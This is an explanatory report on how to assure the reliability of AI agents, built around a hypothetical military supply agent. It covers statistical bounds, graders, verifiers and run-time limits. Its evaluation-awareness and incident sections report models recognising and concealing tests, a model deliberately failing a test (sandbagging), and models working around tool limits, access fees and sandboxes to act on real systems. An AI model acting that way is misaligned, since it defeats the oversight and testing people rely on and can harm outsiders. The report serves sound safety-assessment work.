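The conclusion depends heavily on the 90% belief, so the officer has to be able to defend it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues look for support in simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle without machine learning. Engineers can verify these with established methods, and the assessor can then ask what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no faults in long service. Simulation runs without failures would add confidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned part correct, and that more research is needed on how to support strong enough beliefs.

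For the supply agent, the closest equivalent is the permission system. If the agent's account has no release rights, an unapproved release requires a fault in conventional software with a short specification, and a 90% belief that the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁵ might be reasonable. That belief would be about the permission system, not the model. No permission setting stops the agent from choosing the wrong substitute part, and the officer has nothing comparable to rely on for that failure.

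The developer's track record could also provide evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier agents that all met the 10⁻⁵ target. Showing this by testing would take about 300,000 clean runs per agent, or 2.4 million in total, but would save about 22,000 runs on the ninth. The officer would also have to argue that the new agent is the same kind of product as the earlier eight. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for ordinary software, and it is hardly easier to measure for a model trained on new data.

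They also worked through an example in which an observer wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test starts. Conservative inference makes that belief explicit so that other people can challenge it, which is better than hiding it in a curve, but it doesn't supply evidence for the belief.

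### When more clean runs lower confidence

The theorem still assumes that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor is not sure of this. The two unknowns in their model are x, the probability of failure, and λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is higher, failures come in bursts separated by long stretches of successes.

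In the extreme case where λ is 1, every test in a series has the same result, so the chance of a clean series is 1 − x, however long the series is. A system that fails slightly more often than one time in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests, and the assessor would learn nothing from any test after the first.

In Salako and Zhao's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, the assessor held a 5% belief that the tests were positively correlated. As successful tests accumulated, the assessor's conservative confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the result to assessors who, like the officer, can state only a partial belief. The table below applies the paper's theorem to the officer with the 90% belief, adding a 1% belief that the runs are positively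 correlated.

| Clean runs | Confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 8,300 | 94.4% |
| 10,100 | 95% |
| 44,000 | 98.1% (the peak) |
| 156,000 | 95% |
| 450,000 | 50% |

The fall follows from the worst case, in which the good agent fails exactly once in 100,000 runs and so should have failed four or five times in 450,000. A record with no failures fits that agent less well than it fits tests that cannot show a failure. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be unusually easy or that the grader may be passing failures. The supply agent's grader wrongly passes orders edited after approval, and it would continue to do so however many runs were added.

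The officer's stated belief does not support concluding from 450,000 clean runs that the agent's failure rate is far below 10⁻⁵ until someone has ruled out the less welcome explanations, such as a grader that misses unapproved releases. Most people would draw that conclusion anyway, and they might be right. Testers could check the grader by planting unapproved releases in the log and seeing whether it catches them. The officer would probably learn more from that than from another 100,000 clean runs.

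If the assessor assigns at least some probability to the system having no faults, confidence levels off rather than collapsing, because a faultless system is consistent with a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao consider that belief reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for the machine-learning software in a car.

A few failures can also help in the long run. One failure among many successes shows that the tests can detect failures and that the results are not all bound to be the same. If clean runs then continue for long enough, confidence can approach certainty, although the assessor will need many more of them. But if, for example, the failures are isolated and the assessor began with a strong belief in positive correlation, conservative confidence stays at zero however long testing continues.

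### Forecasting rare failures from the upper tail

A pass-or-fail result does not show how close the system came to failing. A request that triggers an unapproved release one time in 500 will usually pass all ten of ten runs, the same result as a request that never triggers one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to use such differences in the chance of failure to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

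For each query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model's output would show some unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is largest. They found that the largest value seen so far rises in a fairly regular way as a developer tries more queries, so the developer can use a small sample to predict the worst case in a large one. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

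The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability q of each query in the small sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries.

A developer can also use the fitted tail to estimate the chance of at least one bad output among n queries. That chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. For 10,000 independent queries, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad output, it is about 63%.

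In the main experiments, the researchers had a model write queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They then used the top ten queries in samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries in the sample had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which can falsely reassure a developer, 72% of the time, against 34% for the top-ten method.

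Another experiment tested behaviour closer to that of agents. The team generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for the model) and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer that any prompt would produce. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

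These results are useful to a developer who wants early warning, but they are weaker than a bound. The forecasts came without margins of error, and each depended on just ten data points. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to 1,000 times the sample size, always with new queries from the same source, and did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. The method also requires a smooth tail. If the supply agent misbehaves only on one depot's unusual stock code, and that code is missing from the sample, there will be no near misses to extrapolate from.

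The method is also harder to apply to agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a given output from the model. An unapproved release depends on a whole trajectory, including the tool results the agent receives, so testers would have to estimate its probability by running each request many times. The researchers did this for single replies in a smaller test, with 100 to 500 outputs per query, and the forecasts still performed well. But they needed some queries that produced the bad behaviour at least occasionally. The supply agent's testers ran each scenario ten times and saw no failures, so they cannot fit the tail of the distribution.

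## Whether test conditions represent real use

The 0.15% bound on unapproved releases applies only to situations like the ones the testers sampled. If the depots send a different mix of requests, or the agent and its users behave differently in service, the arithmetic is still correct but the bound does not apply to actual use. Running the same scenarios another 10,000 times would tighten the bound but would not fix this mismatch.

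### The mix of requests

An operational profile is the range of situations that a system meets in use and how often each occurs. If requests of kind i make up a share wᵢ of the total, and the agent fails on them with probability pᵢ, its overall failure probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The overall rate can therefore rise when the shares change, even if the agent handles each kind of request exactly as before.

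Suppose the testers ran 2,000 different requests once each without a failure. 1,900 were for items in stock and 100 needed a substitute part, the same mix as in the depots' archive. Then a shortage raises the share of substitutes from 5% to 30%. With only 100 runs on substitutes, the testers can't rule out a failure rate of about 3% on them. An agent that failed at that rate on substitutes and never on other requests would release 0.9% of orders without approval under the new mix, or about 1,600 orders a year, compared with 270 under the old mix.

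Kinds of request missing entirely from the tests cause more trouble. If 1% of real requests are photographs of handwritten forms and the tests included none, the agent might fail on all of them. More tests on other kinds of request therefore cannot bring the upper bound on its overall failure rate below 1%.

Testers can check the profile by sorting a sample of recent real requests by kind and comparing the shares with those in the test set. If the shares differ, testers can reweight the results and add runs for the underrepresented kinds. A new system has no such records, but its developers can run it in "shadow mode", where the agent drafts orders from live requests while clerks still do the real work. If that isn't possible, testers can calculate the bound for several plausible mixes and see whether the officer's decision would change.

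The check also needs repeating, because incoming data can change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies of machine learning in production, notes that a model's performance can then decline while the usual measures of system health, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. Detecting the decline requires monitoring the requests themselves. Many of the studies propose ways to do this, but fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings, so there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

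### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator contains what its builders thought would matter. In the supply agent's simulated depot, an answer might appear on the approval screen immediately, while in a real depot it might take twenty minutes and occasionally arrive twice. An agent that mistook the second copy for approval of the next order would pass every simulated run.

To check a simulator, testers can take several hundred requests that a depot has already handled, run them through the simulated depot and compare the two records. If real officers reject 8% of drafts and simulated ones reject 1%, the testers know that the simulated officers need fixing. This comparison works best for common events. A simulator that matches a depot on 300 ordinary days may still be wrong about a day when the network fails, and testers often want a simulator because they have few records of such days.

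### Test material that the model has already seen

An agent may also pass because its model's training data included the answers. The Princeton team found GAIA answers on public websites and could block them, but testers can rarely inspect a model's training data. If the supplier trained the supply agent's model on five years of archived requests and the testers draw their scenarios from the same archive, the agent may do well more because its model memorized those requests than because it can handle new ones.

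The usual check is to write new requests after training has ended and compare the agent's scores on the new and archived requests. Suppose the agent picks the right substitute part for 96% of 400 archived requests but only 85% of 400 new ones. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, and if the two sets are equally difficult, 85% is the better estimate of how the agent will perform in service. Making them equally difficult takes some care. The new set is also no longer useful for this check once the supplier has used it to improve the agent.

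### Users who come to rely on the agent

During a trial, supply officers know they are being watched, so they probably read every draft order. Suppose the agent gets the quantity wrong in 2% of drafts, or ten a day, and the officers catch 95% of these errors. One wrong order then gets through every two days. If the officers catch only 60% after six months of mostly good drafts, four get through every day, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

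Clerks may also stop spelling out part names once they find that the agent usually understands them. This would shift the operational profile towards harder requests. A short trial will miss both effects. A better check is to slip drafts with known errors into the officers' queue during normal service, withdraw them before any truck moves, and compare the catch rate in the first month with the rate in the sixth. There is little research to draw on here, since most of the papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed involved no human participants.

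### Operational records that lack detail

Data from real use would help with all of these problems, provided the records are good enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) works out how much a missing detail can matter when assessing a self-driving car's safety monitor. The monitor allows or blocks each manoeuvre that the main software proposes, so it can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). The study examines what happens when the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

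They again used conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable case consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In their example, the assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor meets a very strict target, about one failure in ten billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a looser one.

If the monitor never fails, every version of the calculation requires the same number of correct decisions. After a single failure, the number depends heavily on whether the assessor knows what kind of failure it was. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor who knew the kind of failure needed about ten trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knew only that something had failed.

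The assessor with less information ends up more confident because both assessors take the least favourable reading of their evidence. If the failure is known to be a miss, a skeptical assessor can assume that a good monitor's rare failures are nearly all false alarms, which makes the miss strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that there was "one failure" can't infer this, because the failure could have been a false alarm, which is compatible with a good monitor. If the evidence can't exclude the possibility that a good monitor never makes one of the two errors, observing that error once reduces confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it.

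So a method designed to be conservative can produce an optimistic result when the log omits something relevant. Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and using the lowest result. For the supply agent, it would be simpler to record, when each failure happens, whether the agent released an order without approval or held back one that an officer had approved.

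The figures come from worst cases with illustrative targets, so they don't predict how much testing a real car would need. The analysis also assumes a stable operational profile and correct labels, and correct labels can be hard to get. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Likewise, when a supply officer rejects a draft order, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

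### The grader as a measuring instrument

A grader works much like a medical test, in that it misses some real failures and raises false alarms on some good runs. Suppose the supply agent makes two unapproved releases in 2,000 runs, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
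| Good runs | 20 | 1,978 | 1,998 |

The one or two real flags are mixed in with about 20 false ones. If testers counted every flag as a failure, they would estimate a failure rate of 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. They can correct for this on average by estimating the failure rate as (f − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), where f is the share of runs flagged. But the number of false flags will typically vary by four or five from one series to the next, a bigger difference than two real failures would make. A series with only 17 flags would give a negative estimate.

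Somebody therefore has to read the flagged runs, which is manageable when there are about 22. Reading them will not reveal the failures the grader missed. If the grader misses each of the two failures independently, there is a 64% chance it caught both and a 4% chance it caught neither.

Now suppose the grader has the same 80% sensitivity and the testers report no failures. Each run has a probability of 0.8p of producing a detected failure, so the earlier bound of 0.15% becomes 0.15%/0.8, or about 0.19%. That allows for about 340 unapproved releases a year. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20 of 2,000 runs, so a report of no failures almost certainly means that a person reviewed the flags and dismissed them all. If that person was careless, the whole process detects fewer than 80% of failures.

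The 80% is an estimate. If the testers plant 50 unapproved releases and the grader catches 40, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, and at 66% the bound is 0.23%. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones. For instance, if the grader misses every order edited after approval, testers who planted no such orders would not find out.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar approach with an automated monitor for cheating in test runs. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

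A search can also miss incidents because it doesn't cover the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and one of those contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

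### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. With an ordinary mismatch between tests and use, such as too few test requests involving substitute parts, testers can add more, because the agent will treat such a request the same way wherever it comes from. But an agent with evaluation awareness may respond to the signs of testing themselves, and more tests of the same kind would contain the same signs.

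Suppose the supply agent skips approval on 2% of requests that it takes for real and on none that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its failure rate in testing is 4% of 2%, or 0.08%. The testers would expect one or two failures in 2,000 runs and 160 in 200,000. The larger sample would measure the 0.08% rate accurately, but the failure rate at the depots would still be 2%.

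The 96% in this example comes from a real test, where it means something weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of the episodes of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being evaluated, and neither implies that it changed its behaviour.

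In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a tester can't correct a failure rate using only the share of runs that awareness influenced.

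Test awareness may also be concentrated in the tests that matter most. Anthropic estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with high autonomy. An average over all scenarios would understate test awareness in those scenarios.

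There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, described experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recounts a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score. This made it look less capable than it is, whereas in tests of conduct the concern is that a model will look better behaved than it is.

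Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. O'Brien cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also now do more thinking without writing it down. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's latest tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes.

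### Three replies to evaluation awareness

Testers can make tests more realistic. Many clues that distinguish a test from real use are easy to remove, such as a depot called "Test 3", suspiciously round quantities or an empty order history. Replaying real requests with their original attachments is better still. But a more capable model may detect subtler clues, so a test that was realistic enough last year may not be now.

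Organisations can also compare test results with data from real use. If the supply agent double-checks the stock in 90% of test runs and 60% of live ones, the two settings differ in some way, and the testers can look for the cause. Matching rates for common behaviours would give some reassurance about rare ones, though not proof. O'Brien reports that NIST found broad agreement on the need to monitor deployed AI systems, while the methods are still immature.

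The remaining reply is to study the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to them to counter awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words. With that access, researchers can use "steering", altering the model's internal signals while it runs. They can weaken the signal associated with being in a test, rerun the scenario and compare the results. This measures the effect that cheema wants reported. Steering may also disturb other things in the model, so some of the change could be a side effect.

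How much evaluation awareness matters depends on the claim. If the supply agent's account has no release rights, the agent can't release an order whether or not it detects a test. Evaluation awareness is a bigger threat to claims about the agent's choices, such as whether it checks the stock a second time before proposing a substitute.

### When tests reach real systems

Greater realism can also put real people and organisations at risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.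 Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

The cases that Anthropic described in detail came from ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of these cases, Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought that stating more clearly what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. Although the vague instructions were a flaw in the tests, they probably made the tests more like real use.

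Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This protects outsiders, but testers must now study this behaviour on imitation websites and establish again how closely the simulation matches real conditions.

Sometimes a model is wrong about whether it is acting in a simulation or on real systems. In the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI had a different problem in July, when it deliberately allowed internet access while Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment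 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. This belief accompanied worse behaviour, so testers can't assume that awareness of testing always makes an agent look safer than it is. The belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

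Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the test. Both explanations predict good test results, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is right.

### From one agent to several

All 2,000 of the supply agent's runs involved a single agent. If each depot had its own agent, and the agents could read one another's orders, those runs might be a poor guide to how the group would behave.

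If one depot's agent changes an order after approval and the order goes through, another agent that reads the record might do the same, even if it would never have done so alone. The risk in service would then depend on how often an agent first makes such a change and how readily other agents copy it. Runs with a single agent can measure only how often the first change occurs.

Influence of this kind also reduces how much statistical evidence a test provides. The earlier formula for grouped results, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies to agents in a network as well as to repeated runs of a scenario. If the correlation ρ between two agents' results were only 0.1, a network of 100 agents would provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. To make a claim about the group, testers therefore need to run many separate groups and, in some of them, plant a lapse that succeeds.

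## What formal proof and run-time limits can establish

A proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested, but someone must first define the set and the required behaviour exactly. Engineers can do this for much of the software around the supply agent's model, but nobody can yet do it for the model's judgement about what to order.

### How a verifier works

To verify a neural network, an engineer holds its trained weights constant, defines a set of inputs and specifies a condition the outputs must meet. A program called a verifier then searches the set for an input whose output breaks the condition. It returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer if it runs out of time.

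Most networks calculate weighted sums and pass each one through a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 2, calculates a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1), and outputs y = a − b. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. The verifier bounds each part separately. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to settle the question.
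2. The verifier splits the inputs at x = 1, where b stops being zero.
3. Up to x = 1, y equals x, so it is at most 1. Above that, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The condition therefore holds for every input.

If the engineer had asked for y to stay below 0.8, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

Verifying a network with n ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of them by calculating tighter bounds, and split into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

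### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original lookup table took up more than 2 GB, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Testing an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

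*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. It often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs. The team proved for 42 networks that an aircraft directly ahead never produces the advice "clear of conflict". For another property, they found an input on which a network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, and they planned to retrain that network. The verifier timed out on a third property. Proving one other property for 41 networks took 110 hours, and the verifier timed out on four more networks.

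Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of under two minutes each. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on these and some of the other problems.

| Problems | Total | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
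|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (13,000 parameters per network) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (4,000 parameters) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (138 million parameters) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (up to 76,000 parameters) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, including problems chosen to be hard | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

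The overall 94% success rate applies to problems researchers picked for a competition, so it doesn't predict success on other networks. The transformer row is the most relevant to agents because language models use the same basic design. These transformers had only two or three layers, and the researchers had simplified them to make verification feasible. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters.

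A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be an advance, but the competition accepts a reported proof unless a rival tool produces a valid counterexample, and the researchers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples. On other problems, the judges marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

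A correct proof about ACAS Xu covers only the network's advice. Preventing a collision also depends on the sensors, the aircraft and the other pilot.

### Why "appropriate" is harder to prove than "nearby"

Many of the competition's problems ask for local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x′ within a distance δ:

max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ

For an image, this means that no pixel changes by more than δ. Katz and colleagues applied the same test to ACAS Xu. At one input, they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025.

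The distance between two supply requests, measured on their text, is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. "40 batteries" and "400 batteries" differ by one character, but the agent must treat them differently. "Forty batteries" looks less like "40 batteries" but requires the same order. No formula identifies all the requests that mean the same thing or defines an appropriate response, which may depend on stock, priorities and what another depot needs. An agent also reads new tool results after each action, so proving a property of one output would cover only one step of a trajectory.

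One of the competition's two sentence classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Researchers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A proof establishes that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. But a new wording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a message anyone could send.

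### Proof about the software around the model

The rule against unapproved releases is much easier to prove, because conventional software can enforce it. Suppose the supply agent can write draft orders, but only a separate release service can send them to a depot. When an officer approves an order, an approval service issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. Each token covers the exact contents of one order. The release service sends an order only if it comes with a valid, unused token for that order.

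An engineer can then prove that every released order has an officer's approval:

1. At the start, the service has released no orders, so the claim is true.
2. When the model writes text or queries the stock database, the list of released orders doesn't change.
3. When the release service receives an order without a valid token, it refuses, and the list doesn't change.
4. When it receives an order with a valid token, it adds an order that an officer has approved.

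The claim therefore stays true after any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on the model's outputs, so it would hold even if the model produced random text. The model's size doesn't matter either, and the organisation can install a new version without repeating the proof.

If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out unapproved releases, whereas the 2,000 clean test runs were consistent with up to about 270 a year. The proof could also help to justify the officer's 90% prior belief in the permission system.

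The exact definition of a valid token matters. If a token covered only the order number, the agent could change forty batteries to sixty after approval and the order would still go out. Because the token covers the order's contents, the change invalidates it, and the officer has to approve the order again.

Simpler checks can guarantee the form of an order. Software can reject any draft that lacks a listed stock number, a whole-number quantity or a known depot. An engineer can then prove that every order names a known depot, but not that it is the right one. The proof about approval has similar gaps.

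| What can still go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent misleads the officer | Its covering note describes a shortage that doesn't exist |
| The officer approves a wrong order | The draft lists an unsuitable substitute part, and an officer with too many drafts to read misses it |
| An order bypasses the release service | An older ordering system still sends orders directly to the depot |
| The software differs from the design | An update removes the check that a token is unused |

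A release service that refused every order would also satisfy the rule, so the organisation needs separate evidence that the agent gets supplies to people who need them.

### Testing with a substitute for the model

The proof covers a design, so testers still need to check that the running software follows that design. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without waiting for the model to misbehave. The team, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, replaces the model with a stand-in that returns preset outputs. Tracing software records each step the agent system takes, and automatic checks compare the record with the expected behaviour.

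For the supply agent, the stand-in could call the release service without a token. The test passes if the service refuses, logs the attempt and sends nothing to the depot. Testers might need 30,000 runs to see the real model make a one-in-10,000 mistake. With the stand-in, they can test the system's response to that mistake in one run and repeat the test after every software update. They can also replay the model's recorded output from a real failure to check that a repair works. Kohl and colleagues report that these methods made it faster to find the causes of failures in their case studies.

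These tests do not measure how often the real model will make the mistake. Recordings can also go out of date. If an engineer rewrites the description of the order form, the real model may no longer respond as it did in the recording. Huo and colleagues therefore want tool stand-ins that also reproduce how tool descriptions affect an agent's reasoning.

Developers could make much more use of this kind of testing. Many already record trajectories, but Huo and colleagues found that they rarely turn what they learn into reusable tests. Only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, performance, privacy and policy compliance. There is also no widely accepted standard for how much of an agent's behaviour tests should exercise.

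### Limits that apply while the system runs

The release service checks whether an officer has approved an action. Other rules concern an action's effects, which depend on the situation at the time. Engineers enforce such rules with run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one version, the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches an untrusted controller and a switch transfers control to a trusted backup when the monitor predicts a violation.

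*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. Let x be the current state, u the action that the untrusted controller proposes, and f(x, u) the predicted next state. With S as the set of safe states, the system does the following:

- If f(x, u) is in S, it carries out u.
- Otherwise, it carries out the backup action.

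S must include only states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits. This excludes some states that are within limits at the moment. For example, an aircraft diving steeply just above its minimum altitude may be unable to pull out in time.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate this during flight. Their software simulates the backup manoeuvre from a given state for a fixed time. It records the smallest margin to any limit along the way and checks whether the aircraft ends up in a condition known to be safe, such as level flight. With h as the margin to the limits, h_b as the margin inside the known safe condition, and x(t) as the simulated state after t seconds, the score is

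h_S(x) = min { h_b(x(T)), smallest h(x(t)) for t from 0 to T }

A state is in S if its score is zero or more.

A safety claim based on run-time assurance doesn't depend on the learned controller if five conditions hold:

- The system starts in S.
- The monitor's predictions are correct or err towards caution.
- The backup works from every state in S.
- The switch acts in time.
- The learned controller has no other way to act.

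Safety then follows step by step, much as it did for the release service. At each step, either the proposed action keeps the system in S, or the backup replaces that action and keeps the system in S.

The supply agent could have a limit of this kind to keep at least 20 batteries in reserve at a depot. Before releasing an order, a program subtracts the quantity ordered from the stock figure. If fewer than 20 batteries would remain, it holds the order and passes it to a clerk. As long as the stock figure is correct, the depot will keep its reserve whatever the model proposes. If the database returns yesterday's figure, the condition about predictions fails.

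### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flew with a learned controller under run-time limits. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the programme with the Air Force. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers first loaded their AI software into the aircraft in December 2022. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the programme made 21 test flights by September 2023, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

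The X-62A's safety system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

| Part | X-62A | Supply agent |
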